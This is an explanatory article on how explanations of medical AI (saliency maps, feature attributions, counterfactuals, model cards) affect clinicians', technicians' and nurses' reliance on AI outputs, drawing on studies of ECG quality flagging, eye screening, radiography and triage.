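# What clinicians, technicians, executives and patients need from explanations of medical AI, and how to prevent over-trust and under-trust

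## What counts as an explanation, and what is appropriate reliance?

Medical AI systems are computer programs that learn patterns from past patients' records, images or recordings and apply them to new patients' data. The output may be a diagnosis, a risk figure, a place in a queue or a warning that a recording is too poor to read. Usually a person has to decide whether to follow that output before it affects the patient's care.

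Explanations of medical AI exist to help people decide whether to rely on an output. In the broad sense that suits a clinic, an explanation is any information about an output, or the system behind it, that helps someone understand or judge it. Many writers use a narrower sense. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes explainability as letting users understand how the technology arrives at its predictions. The broad sense also includes test results and confidence figures, which don't show how the system works but bear directly on whether to believe an output.

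### Who meets the AI, and what they can decide

*Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms* (Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) describes how Portal Telemedicina, a Brazilian digital healthcare organisation, handles electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. A technician at a clinic in a remote part of Brazil records the ECG and forwards it to a doctor for diagnosis.

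The technician is the first to see the AI's output. If the clinic has a quality system that flags recordings too poor to read, the flag appears while the patient is still in the building, and the technician decides whether to record again. The cause may be a misplaced electrode, a fraying wire or the patient moving. Next, a triage system ranks traces by urgency, and a nurse can accept the order or move a patient up. The doctor who reads the trace may see a suggested diagnosis beside it, and decides what goes into the report. A treating clinician then acts on the report, perhaps without knowing that an AI contributed to it, and the patient can agree to the treatment, question it or refuse it.

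An executive never looks at this trace, but decides which system to buy, which patients and machines to use it on, and when to switch it off.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, including former military staff and government scientists. What they wanted explained depended on their responsibilities at the time, and nearly all of them had held more than one role, so a job title is an imperfect guide to the explanation someone needs. For example, a cardiologist who reads traces in the morning and sits on a purchasing committee in the afternoon needs different information for each task. Only about half of the interviewees said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had.

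### Explaining one output, and explaining the system

Some explanations concern a single output. The technical literature calls them local. Four kinds matter here:

- A *saliency map* is a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image or trace most influenced the output. On a flagged ECG, the stretch that weighed most might appear in red and the rest in cooler colours.
- A *feature attribution* gives each input a score for how far it pushed the output up or down. For a patient with chest pain, a triage system might list "age 71, plus 12 points; heart rate 118, plus 9; normal blood pressure, minus 4".
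- A *counterfactual explanation* shows how the input would have to differ for the output to change. Lucic and colleagues made one by replacing the faulty part of a poor ECG with a normal stretch.
- A *confidence score* is the system's stated probability that its output is right, such as "unreadable, 90%". The score is calibrated if outputs marked 90% turn out right nine times in ten.

Other explanations are global, meaning they describe the whole system and stay the same for every patient. The standard example is the *model card*, a short document stating what a model is for, what data its makers trained and tested it on, how well it performs and where it is weak. In their mock card for the ECG system, Lucic and colleagues restrict its use to two types of machine and warn that the data include few patients over 80.

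A saliency map or feature attribution can look more authoritative than it is. Many come from a second, simpler program that imitates the original system for cases close to the one being explained. LIME, a widely used method, works this way, and Hildt points out that it may misrepresent what the original model does. She cites a study by Shad and colleagues, who trained three neural networks to sort brain scans into four grades of dementia. Each network classified more than 82% of the test scans correctly. LIME highlighted some of the same brain regions for all three networks but also different regions for each, and a doctor looking at only one of the overlays could not have seen that they differed.

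### Trust is what people think, reliance is what they do

The terms for inappropriate reliance are older than medical AI and were developed for automation such as autopilots and factory controls. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is choosing to turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor the system poorly or make bad decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation, which they traced mostly to false alarms. These often arise because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without considering how the people around the machine will then perform.

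Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as central to appropriate reliance and give examples of both over-trust and under-trust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

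Lee and See define trust as the attitude that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. Here, for simplicity, "trust" means what a person believes about how reliable the AI is, and "reliance" means the action. Over-trust and under-trust are then mistaken beliefs, while over-reliance and under-reliance are mistaken actions. Trust and reliance can differ because actions also depend on factors such as workload, lack of time, or confidence in one's own skill. A nurse may think highly of a triage system but have no time to open it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds the opposite case, in which someone distrusts a system but has to rely on it anyway.

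A questionnaire on trust doesn't measure reliance. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 75% of 57 clinicians expressed trust in AI for stable ward patients and 44% for critically ill ones. These opinions about kinds of patient are useful for planning where to introduce a system, but they don't show what the same clinicians would do with a particular recommendation.

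Studies that recorded both what people said about their trust in AI and what they did found that the two were only loosely related. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (2026) presents a questionnaire on trust in AI health advice. Among 146 participants whose own first judgement of urgency differed from the AI's, trust scores had a correlation of 0.35 with moving towards the AI's advice, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation for an older survey of trust in automated systems was 0.24. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

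Even if questionnaire scores correlated more strongly with how often someone follows the AI, they would not show whether that person follows it in the right cases. The better design is to ask about trust and also log decisions. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) did this with 68 professionals, 59 of them nurses, who worked through 21 written cases. It examined a three-item trust measure alongside each choice to accept or reject the AI's recommendation.

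### Four outcomes

Judging reliance requires one more fact, namely whether the advice was right.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance (also called correct self-reliance) |

A doctor over-relies on an AI when they send a patient home because it wrongly called the ECG normal, and under-relies on it when they overrule a correct warning.

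The table is hard to fill in. If a doctor has already reached the same conclusion as the AI, nobody can tell whether she followed it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states. Researchers therefore usually ask people to commit to an answer, then show them the advice and let them change their minds, as in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Even then, scoring methods differ, so two studies can report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour. If the doctor and the AI are both wrong and the doctor stays wrong after seeing the advice, an older method counts this as over-reliance, while a newer one leaves the case out because the AI changed nothing.

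When first answers are recorded, results can differ widely between the rows of the table. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists kept their own correct answer against wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases. A single "trust" score would not have shown that they resisted wrong advice well but rarely used correct advice to fix their mistakes.

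### The ideal rule

The table classifies a decision using the correct answer, which nobody at the bedside knows yet. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) think this makes it a poor definition of good behaviour. They imagine two identical loan applications on which the AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the table, following the AI was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although no lender could have told the applications apart.

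Their alternative is to judge the strategy instead of the result. Following the AI on a case is appropriate when it is more likely than you to be right on that case. If you are right 60% of the time, the AI is right 99.999% of the time, and you have nothing else to go on, then following it is the right decision, even if this is one of the rare cases it gets wrong. The table would count that sound decision as over-reliance. Researchers can still count the outcomes in the table, and luck matters much less over hundreds of cases, but the table is a bad way to judge one doctor on one patient.

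The most important words in the rule are "on that case", and they are why average accuracy isn't enough. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 ECGs are ordinary and 200 come from patients with pacemakers. The AI reads 95% of the ordinary ECGs correctly but only 60% of the pacemaker ones. The doctor reads 85% of each group correctly.

| Who decides | Correct readings out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 850 |
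| AI alone | 880 |
| AI on ordinary traces, doctor on pacemakers | 930 |
| AI on 800 traces picked at random, doctor on the other 200 | 874 |

The AI is better on average, so someone who knew only the averages would always follow it and get 880 readings right. Getting another 50 right depends entirely on knowing when not to follow it. This is why Lee and See asked that trust be specific, meaning that it should vary with the function and the situation as the machine's capability does. An explanation of the whole system can also help here with a single patient. A doctor who has read on a model card that the training data contained few people over 80 has a reason to look twice at the trace of an 84-year-old.

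The doctor in the bottom row of the table fails in a different way, taking the AI's reading exactly as often as the doctor who reaches 930 but doing worse than the AI alone. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish following the AI too often or too seldom overall from following it on the wrong cases. They argue that confusing the two has led researchers into contradictions. In several experiments, people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers sorted the errors by the usual table, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should have followed it less. If the problem is that people can't tell which cases to follow the AI on, getting them to rely on it more or less overall won't fix it.

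Averages also hide differences between individual outputs. Lucic and colleagues report that about 7.5% of examinations at Portal Telemedicina's clinics are of low quality. The first version of the ECG quality system caught 42% of the bad recordings, and 68% of its flags were correct. These figures imply an overall accuracy of roughly 94%, only slightly above the 92.5% that a system would score if it never flagged anything.

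The rule also depends on the person's own chance of being right, which is easy to forget. A junior doctor may be right to follow advice that a specialist would be right to overrule. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimated this chance from how a person had done on similar earlier cases and compared it with the AI's calibrated confidence. When only one of the two was right, this comparison identified which one better than the AI's confidence alone did. Without such help, people have to guess their own accuracy, and Fok and Weld concede that following the rule can make results worse when people guess badly.

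The rule also treats every mistake as equally bad, but in medicine some mistakes do more harm than others. Guo and colleagues account for this by comparing expected payoffs instead of the probability of being right. Repeating an ECG is a small nuisance for a patient who is already in the clinic, whereas missing a bad recording can mean another long journey, so a technician may be right to repeat a flagged recording even when the flag is probably wrong.

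## What do technicians and triage nurses need?

Technicians and triage nurses usually have minutes to decide, with the patient in front of them. The technician can move an electrode and record again, and the nurse can send someone ahead of the queue. An explanation is useful to them if it makes these decisions easier and they can understand it before the next patient arrives.

### The ECG quality system in Brazil

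At Portal Telemedicina, often no one noticed a bad recording until a doctor opened the trace, and by then many patients had left. Lucic and colleagues built the quality system to catch these recordings sooner.

They drew 10,000 ECGs from the company's records, half of them labelled unreadable by doctors, and used most of them to train a neural network to sort pictures of traces into readable and unreadable. The labels didn't include the cause of the problem, so when the system flags a bad trace, the technician still has to work out whether to reattach an electrode, replace a wire or ask the patient to lie still.

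To find out which explanations might fill this gap, the researchers interviewed nine of the company's staff (two executives, three developers and four technicians) for about an hour each. Everyone saw the same poor ECG explained first with the counterfactual, then with a saliency map and finally with the mock model card.

All nine found the saliency map useful, and almost all thought it the best choice for a technician with a flagged recording. One wanted to show only the map, reasoning that "the less information, the better". The map at least shows the technician where to look. On a standard ECG, each chest trace depends mainly on one electrode, so a red patch on a single trace may be enough for an experienced technician to find a loose electrode.

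Participants liked having the counterfactual alongside the map, because a technician could see the fault on the map and compare it with a correct recording. Lucic and colleagues recommend the counterfactual for training, when there is time to compare the two. No participants, including the technicians, thought a technician would use a model card while checking a recording. Most considered it better suited to executives and doctors.

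These are opinions about mock-ups, and nobody in the study used an explanation to fix a recording. Participants liked saliency maps, but that doesn't show that the maps improve decisions. The study included no clinicians or patients, so its claims about them are second-hand. The idea that doctors would want a model card comes from staff who remembered doctors asking how many patients were in the training data. The remark that some doctors leave their work to the AI because they think it does the job better is also second-hand. The study's best evidence is about technicians, and it comes from four people.

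### What a missing flag means

None of the three explanations deals with the recordings that the system doesn't flag, which are the great majority. The published figures are enough to work out what a missing flag is worth. Take 1,000 recordings, of which 75 are unreadable. The system catches 42% of those, and 68% of its flags are correct. Rounded to whole recordings, this gives:

| | Unreadable | Readable |
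|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 32 | 15 |
| **Not flagged** | 44 | 910 |

If technicians repeat every flagged recording and the repeats succeed, 32 patients avoid a return journey and 15 have an unnecessary second recording. That seems worthwhile, and Lucic and colleagues considered the performance good enough for a first version.

The bottom row shows that 4.6% of recordings without a flag are unreadable (about one in 22), compared with a 7.5% chance (about one in 13) before the system gave any output. The absence of a flag is therefore only weak evidence that a recording is fine, even though a flag is strong evidence that something is wrong.

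A technician could easily overestimate the system and stop checking. Suppose, as an invented example, that 150 of every 1,000 first attempts at a trace are unreadable, and that technicians spot half of them by eye and repeat them. The other 75 go to the doctor. If the clinic then installs the system and technicians stop checking, a system that catches 42% of the 150 finds 63 and lets 87 through, which is 12 more than before. If technicians keep checking and use the system's flags as well, only about 44 get through. The real numbers would differ, partly because the system might do better on the obvious faults that technicians already notice. But whenever technicians can spot more bad traces by eye than the system can, replacing their check with the system's makes things worse.

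So a technician needs to be told something like, "If the system flags a recording, repeat it unless you have a good reason not to. If it doesn't, check the recording as carefully as you would without the system, because the system misses more than half of the bad ones." A green tick beside every unflagged recording would wrongly suggest that those recordings don't need checking.

The technician also needs figures that apply to the clinic. On a test set in which half of the recordings were unreadable, 97% of the system's flags were correct, but in the clinics only 68% were. The figure fell because unreadable recordings are rarer in the clinics, not because the system got worse at recognising them. It wrongly flagged roughly 1.5% of the good recordings in both settings, but the clinics have about 12 good recordings for every bad one, so false flags make up a much larger share of all flags.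 A technician who had been told "97%" would soon notice that about a third of the flags were wrong, and might start ignoring them.

### The trial that was meant to follow

Lucic and colleagues planned to test the system in six clinics under three conditions: the flag alone, the flag with a saliency map, and no AI. Each clinic would use two of the conditions, switching halfway through. Two clinics would test each pair in opposite orders, so that the order didn't favour either condition.

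After each flag, the technician would press buttons to show whether they agreed with the system and whether they repeated the recording. The two would usually match, but in an emergency a technician might agree that the trace was bad and still have no time to repeat it. Doctors would supply the correct answers, so the researchers could see how many repeats had been necessary and how many bad recordings the technicians had caught.

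This is a much better test than asking people which explanation they like, because it follows technicians in their ordinary work and would separate the effect of the map from that of the flag. But with six clinics, only one would follow each order of conditions. A technician who learns from the flags to recognise a bad trace will still recognise one after the switch to no AI, which would make the system look less useful than it was. And the researchers planned to treat frequent agreement with the system as a sign of trust, although a technician who had stopped thinking would agree most often.

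The planned questionnaire has a similar problem. It asks technicians to rate the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time". For a system that misses 58% of bad recordings, strong agreement would indicate over-trust, and a successful training session should lower the score.

The 2022 paper described the trial as work in progress and invited comments on the design. The researchers don't appear to have published results since, so it is still unknown whether the saliency maps helped the technicians.

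### Eye screening in Thailand

Google had by then placed an AI system in clinics in Thailand, where nurses worked with its output. The nurses photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to look for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, and a specialist's reading could take up to ten weeks, according to Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*, which reproduces part of an MIT Technology Review article. The AI could in principle answer while the patient waited, and Google put its accuracy at over 90%.

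For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. The fieldwork took eight months and covered the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The researchers found that social and environmental conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. Accuracy measured on stored photographs doesn't capture these conditions.

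The nurses already assessed each photograph before an ophthalmologist reviewed it. Most told Beede and colleagues that they felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present, but their ability varied. A nurse who read photographs well could use the AI result as a second opinion, while for a less skilled colleague it could be the only dependable one, so one standard explanation would not have suited both.

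A larger study of the Thai programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and retinal specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The programme referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, for reasons that included disease, poor eyesight and photographs that nobody could grade.

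If the problem is the photograph, the nurse may be able to take a better one and save the patient a journey, like the technician with a bad ECG. Another photograph won't help if the problem is the retina. If the screen showed only "refer", she wouldn't know whether to retake the photograph.

### Radiographers with an unreliable AI

Unlike the Brazilian interviews and the Thai fieldwork, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared decisions made with and without an explanation. It tested 94 people who take X-rays, of whom 54 were student radiographers and 40 were qualified. Each participant looked at up to three examinations of a hand or arm and said whether each one showed an injury or other abnormality. They answered again after seeing a saliency map, and a third time after seeing the AI's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage.

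The AI had done well on laboratory images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the experiment, so the results also show the effect of wrong advice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

| | Before any AI output | After the saliency map | After the diagnosis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 49.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| **AI wrong** | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |

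When the AI was right, the saliency map on its own made no difference, and the stated diagnosis helped a good deal. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell, though the drop could be due to chance. The map did the most harm on X-rays that actually showed an abnormality. On those X-rays, the two groups' average score fell from about 66% to 58% after the map, then rose to 72% after the diagnosis. Without a diagnosis, people have to guess what the coloured area on the map means, which is a reason to give technicians the flag and the map together.

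The AI's confidence scores were not much help in deciding which diagnoses to believe. It gave a wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence in one examination and a correct diagnosis with 83.6% in another. A technician would be better off with no confidence score than with one this unreliable.

Students were more easily swayed by the AI than qualified radiographers were. They said its diagnosis had changed their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the radiographers. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and the radiographers' by 4.3. Yet average reported trust, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell by 0.7 points in both groups over the experiment, so the students' ratings gave little indication of how readily they would follow the AI.

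These effect sizes don't carry over to a modern clinic. Rainey and colleagues collected the data in 2021, and 40 of the participants looked at the X-rays on a mobile phone. Their accuracy before any AI output was 52%, close to chance. But the students gained slightly less than qualified staff when the AI was right (13.0 points against 14.7) and lost about twice as much when it was wrong, which matters for any department that gives new recruits an AI system on their first day.

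Telling people to be careful may not be enough. In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, radiographers' certainty in their diagnoses fell by 20–40% when they worked through a checklist for using AI, but only three of them changed a diagnosis. Doubt is useful to a technician only if it leads to an action, such as rechecking a particular part of the image.

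### Triage nurses

A triage nurse has three to five minutes to decide how urgent a case is from the patient's complaint, vital signs and history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. That leaves the nurse no time to interpret a chart of feature attributions.

A tool in three American emergency departments deals with this by putting the attributions into words. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the diagnostics company Danaher, describe it in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*. The tool estimates the patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission to hospital, and converts these risks into a recommended level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Within seconds the nurse sees the level and the main reasons for it in plain language, and can choose a different level.

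This fits what triage staff prefer. In *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, Hong, Crowder and colleagues reviewed 40 studies and found that clinicians considered technical visualisations a burden and wanted written summaries in line with clinical guidelines. The Brazilian staff wanted a picture, which is consistent with this finding because colour is the quickest way to show where a fault is in an ECG. An explanation such as "fast heart rate, aged 78, short of breath" has no location to show, so a sentence is quicker.

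The reasons on the screen can only include data that the tool has. The American tool uses age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. It has no information about whether the patient looks grey, struggles to finish a sentence or seems frightened. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* reports that Swedish nurses who moved from telephone to text-based triage complained of losing their "clinical ear", the ability to hear urgency in a caller's voice. A nurse in an emergency department can still see and hear the patient, and what she notices is the best reason to overrule the tool, so she needs to know what the tool leaves out. She could learn a fixed list of its inputs once, in training, which would take no time at the desk.

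#### What happened when nurses used the tool

Taylor and colleagues compared the six months before and after each department began using the same tool. The news article *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) summarises their study of 176,648 patients. After the change, nurses were better at identifying patients who would need critical care, and patients moved through the departments faster. Levin and colleagues report that the share of visits in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%.

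A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as seasonal changes in who comes to the hospital. Taylor and colleagues also couldn't show that the faster care improved patients' health. This gap is important because triage shifted towards lower urgency, and a patient whom a nurse wrongly places in level 4 may wait a long time before anyone reassesses them.

The nurses also recorded whether they agreed with each recommendation. Those who often agreed generally did better than the AI alone, and those who seldom agreed always did worse than the AI. Taylor and colleagues point out that the nurses who often agreed may simply have been better at triage, so this result doesn't show that nurses should agree more.

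Better nurses could agree with the AI more often even if it had no influence on them. Imagine two nurses who sort patients into urgent and not urgent without looking at the AI, which is right 80% of the time. One nurse is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and all mistakes are independent. The better nurse will agree with the AI on 74% of patients (both right on 72%, both wrong on 2%), and the weaker nurse on 56%. Agreement rises with skill because the more often a nurse is right, the more often she will match a machine that is usually right. A target for agreement would push the better nurse to give up some of her correct objections.

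Agreement rates from other hospitals are weak evidence of how much nurses rely on AI. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites Canadian and Australian studies in which AI recommendations matched expert nurses' assessments in 76% to 92% of cases. That is reassuring about the AI, but it isn't an acceptance rate, and the remaining cases can't be counted as overrides, because an override happens only when a nurse sees a recommendation and decides against it. To judge overrides, a hospital would have to record the nurse's own triage level first, then the AI's, then the final choice, and later check which was right. Such figures from routine triage are hard to find. The field is young. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, searched a decade of publications and found eight studies that met their criteria.

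Nurses' objections may also improve the result more for some questions than for others. Nover and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses to predict which patients the hospital would admit, and compared their answers with a model's. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, and combining the two was no better than using the model alone, according to a summary by the medical information service epocrates. A hospital planning beds may therefore gain little by asking nurses to correct the model's prediction. Their corrections may help more with judging urgency, since some of the nurses in Taylor and colleagues' study did better at this than the AI.

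#### Permission to disagree

A nurse who has a good reason to overrule the AI may still hesitate if she expects to be blamed for it. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals who had all used the same AI system for at least three months. The nurses could override its recommendations and remained responsible for the final decision.

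The survey asked whether nurses felt able to use the system, question it and report concerns about it without fear of blame. Those who did had a more favourable attitude to using it (standardised coefficient 0.40). The association was about as strong for finding the AI's reasons understandable (0.39) and slightly stronger for a good fit with the nurses' work (0.48). All the answers came from one questionnaire at one time, so they can't show what caused what. A favourable attitude to the system also doesn't mean that a nurse knows when to overrule it.

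Still, the finding suggests that a clear explanation won't do much good in a department where nurses are afraid to act on it. Before a triage system goes live, nurses need to know who is accountable for the result if they follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. They also need to know when the system has acted without them. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* mentions tools that can reorder an emergency queue with little human input. Nurses can't object to changes they don't know about, so such a system should at least show them which patients have moved down the queue and why.

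## What do clinicians say they need?

Clinicians who diagnose and treat patients have to combine an AI's output with the patient's history, the examination and other test results, and they are responsible for the decision. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) summarises two interview studies from 2019 that cover much of what clinicians have asked for since.

Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians who were familiar with AI-based tools. The clinicians valued feature attributions because these drew attention to the patient characteristics behind a prediction. They cared less for examples of similar past patients, since patients with similar records can have very different outcomes. They wanted a certainty score with each prediction because knowing the system's accuracy wasn't enough.

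Cai and colleagues interviewed pathologists about an AI that helps diagnose prostate cancer. The pathologists asked about the system as a whole, including its training data and how readily it calls a sample cancerous. An accuracy figure doesn't show that tendency. For example, two systems could each read 90 of 100 samples correctly, where half the samples are cancerous. If all ten of one system's mistakes are healthy samples called cancerous, its "no cancer" results are always right. If the other system's mistakes are all missed cancers, 10 of its 60 "no cancer" results are wrong. A pathologist who knows only that a system is "90% accurate" can't tell whether to recheck its negative results.

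Later studies add detail to these requests, which concern the system, the individual patient and what to do next.

### Facts about the system

Mingels (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in late 2024 for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The clinicians all worked in academic or specialist hospitals. Above all, they wanted to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data. One asked whether a model trained only on cancers at one stage of lymph node spread would still suit a patient at the next stage. They also wanted to know where the data came from, which patients the developers had left out and how many patients the data covered.

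Mingels gives an example of what can go wrong without this information. A Dutch tool called INFLUENCE estimates the risk that breast cancer will return after curative treatment. Zhao and colleagues used it to guide the choice of initial treatment, which it was not designed for, and its recommendations were inadequate.

The clinicians saw a large number of training patients as a sign of a good model. This is only partly right, because data from 100,000 adults may be of little use for a child.

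They also struggled with the usual measure of performance, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. AUC measures how well the model ranks patients overall, but a doctor has to act at a particular cut-off. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still have the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for the question at hand. Several preferred to see those two kinds of error directly. Another could work out what the measures meant but not whether a given value was good.

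Mingels then showed everyone a model card, a checklist used for academic papers, and a "Model Facts" sheet based on summaries of drugs' benefits and risks, all describing the same model. The participants liked the model card least, although Portal Telemedicina's staff had expected doctors to want one. They preferred the first page of Model Facts, but it left out the training population they had asked about. The ranking is weak evidence about the formats because the documents also differed in content and everyone saw them in the same order. The complaint about the missing information is more useful, since a developer can add it.

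Clinicians and AI experts disagreed about how to enforce a system's limits. Some experts wanted the software to refuse to make predictions for patients outside its intended population. Several clinicians wanted to decide for themselves, and one said that some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests. Fitness is a good reason to treat a 72-year-old like a younger patient, but it doesn't show that the model will be accurate for her. There was also disagreement about pop-up warnings, because some clinicians expected their colleagues to ignore them.

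Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians, in fields from general practice to surgery, for about half an hour each. In five of the interviews, the clinician brought up the training data, testing or sample size without being asked. This matters because people tend to agree that information is important when an interviewer asks about it.

### Facts about the patient

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) compared three ways of explaining a prediction about one patient. They interviewed 15 German professionals, including 12 cardiologists and two heart failure nurses, about a prototype that warns when a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. The prototype calculates the risk from seven blood values.

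Every participant saw a bar chart of feature attributions, a table of counterfactuals and a short rule based on two of the blood values. The chart came from SHAP, a widely used method for calculating feature attributions. The results table shows how many participants gave each response.

| | Ranked it first | Said it helped them understand | Found it incomplete | Said it helped with trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
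| **Feature attributions** | 12 | 14 | 5 | 11 |
| **Counterfactuals** | 1 | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| **Two-value rule** | 2 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Participants liked the bar chart because they could read it quickly, but some wanted it to show normal ranges and changes over time. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little to him, but that a tenfold rise would make him call the patient immediately.

Six participants misread the counterfactuals as a series of measurements over time, although each row showed a separate hypothetical case. This mistake is dangerous in heart failure because a doctor could take a hypothetical improvement for a real one. The two-value rule was easy to read, but ten participants found it too simple to be very useful. Specialists already knew that those two values mattered.

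#### Why a simple chart can seem unbelievable

The clinicians Röber and colleagues interviewed also tended to prefer feature attributions. But one wondered whether the decision was "really then that simple", and another found a chart of these attributions almost "not believable" when a decision depended on many factors.

There is a mathematical reason to share their doubt. SHAP starts from an average prediction and divides the difference between that and the patient's own prediction among the inputs. Clinical findings often matter in combination, and the division hides this. Suppose, as an invented example, that fever alone raises a patient's risk by 5 points, a fast heart rate alone also raises it by 5, and the two together raise it by 30. For simplicity, take a patient with neither as the starting point. SHAP considers each order in which the findings could be added and takes the average:

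- If fever comes first, it adds 5 points.
- If fever comes second, it adds the remaining 25.
- The average is 15, and the same calculation gives 15 for heart rate.

The chart would show two bars of 15 points each. A doctor couldn't see from it that either finding alone would hardly have mattered.

Röber and colleagues suggest that experienced clinicians may dismiss such a chart, because nobody would need an AI if the decision were that easy. They also warn that a chart that matches clinicians' expectations may stop them from looking further. Ten of the 15 participants in the heart failure study said the feature attributions agreed with their own experience. But the model can weigh the expected blood values heavily and still be wrong about the patient.

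#### When explanations disagree

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) tested how much clinicians mind a faulty explanation. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate. Participants saw alerts for two real patients, each with two lists of the main factors behind the alert, produced by different explanation methods. For one patient, the vital sign that had triggered the alarm was at the top of the first list but missing from the second.

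The disagreement didn't worry the clinicians much, because they would examine the patient anyway. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

This is a sensible attitude to an alert that prompts a bedside check. But both alerts in the study were correct, so ignoring a poor explanation could not have caused harm. If an alert were false, an implausible list of factors might be the only clue on the screen that something was wrong. Rahman and colleagues call for research on cases where the prediction conflicts with what the clinician expects.

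Six participants also asked to see how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. The AI experts in the Dutch study wanted a range of uncertainty so that clinicians would notice when a patient was unusual. Uncertainty estimates help only if they are calibrated, and the confidence scores that radiographers saw in the experiment by Rainey and colleagues were not.

### What to do next

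Ten of the 14 intensive care clinicians wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate or blood pressure. One senior nurse said that listing length of stay as a factor adds nothing, because staff already know that patients who stay longer run a higher risk of complications. A junior nurse wanted the alert to name a possible cause, such as sepsis, instead of just a high temperature or heart rate.

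Counterfactuals seem to offer this kind of help, since they show which changes would lower the predicted risk. Six participants in the heart failure study thought counterfactuals could guide treatment, and one said they showed which therapies to pursue. Others saw the danger in this. A table might show a lower risk with more haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and lead someone to order a transfusion the patient didn't need.

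A counterfactual describes what would change the model's output, which may not be what would help the patient. The strongest influence on the predicted risk was NT-proBNP, a substance that rises in the blood when the heart is under strain. Doctors can't treat it directly, and lowering it without relieving the strain wouldn't help the patient. To recommend a treatment, a system needs evidence of the treatment's effects, which an explanation of its prediction can't supply.

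Clinicians also need help prioritizing patients. The prototype recommends routine checks for a risk of up to 33%, closer monitoring up to 66% and an alert above that. The two-value rule put the patient's risk between 67% and 100%, and one cardiologist objected that he couldn't tell from this range which of two high-risk patients to see first.

One senior intensive care doctor said he would trust the tool to give him a list of patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose.

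### When clinicians want more, and when they want less

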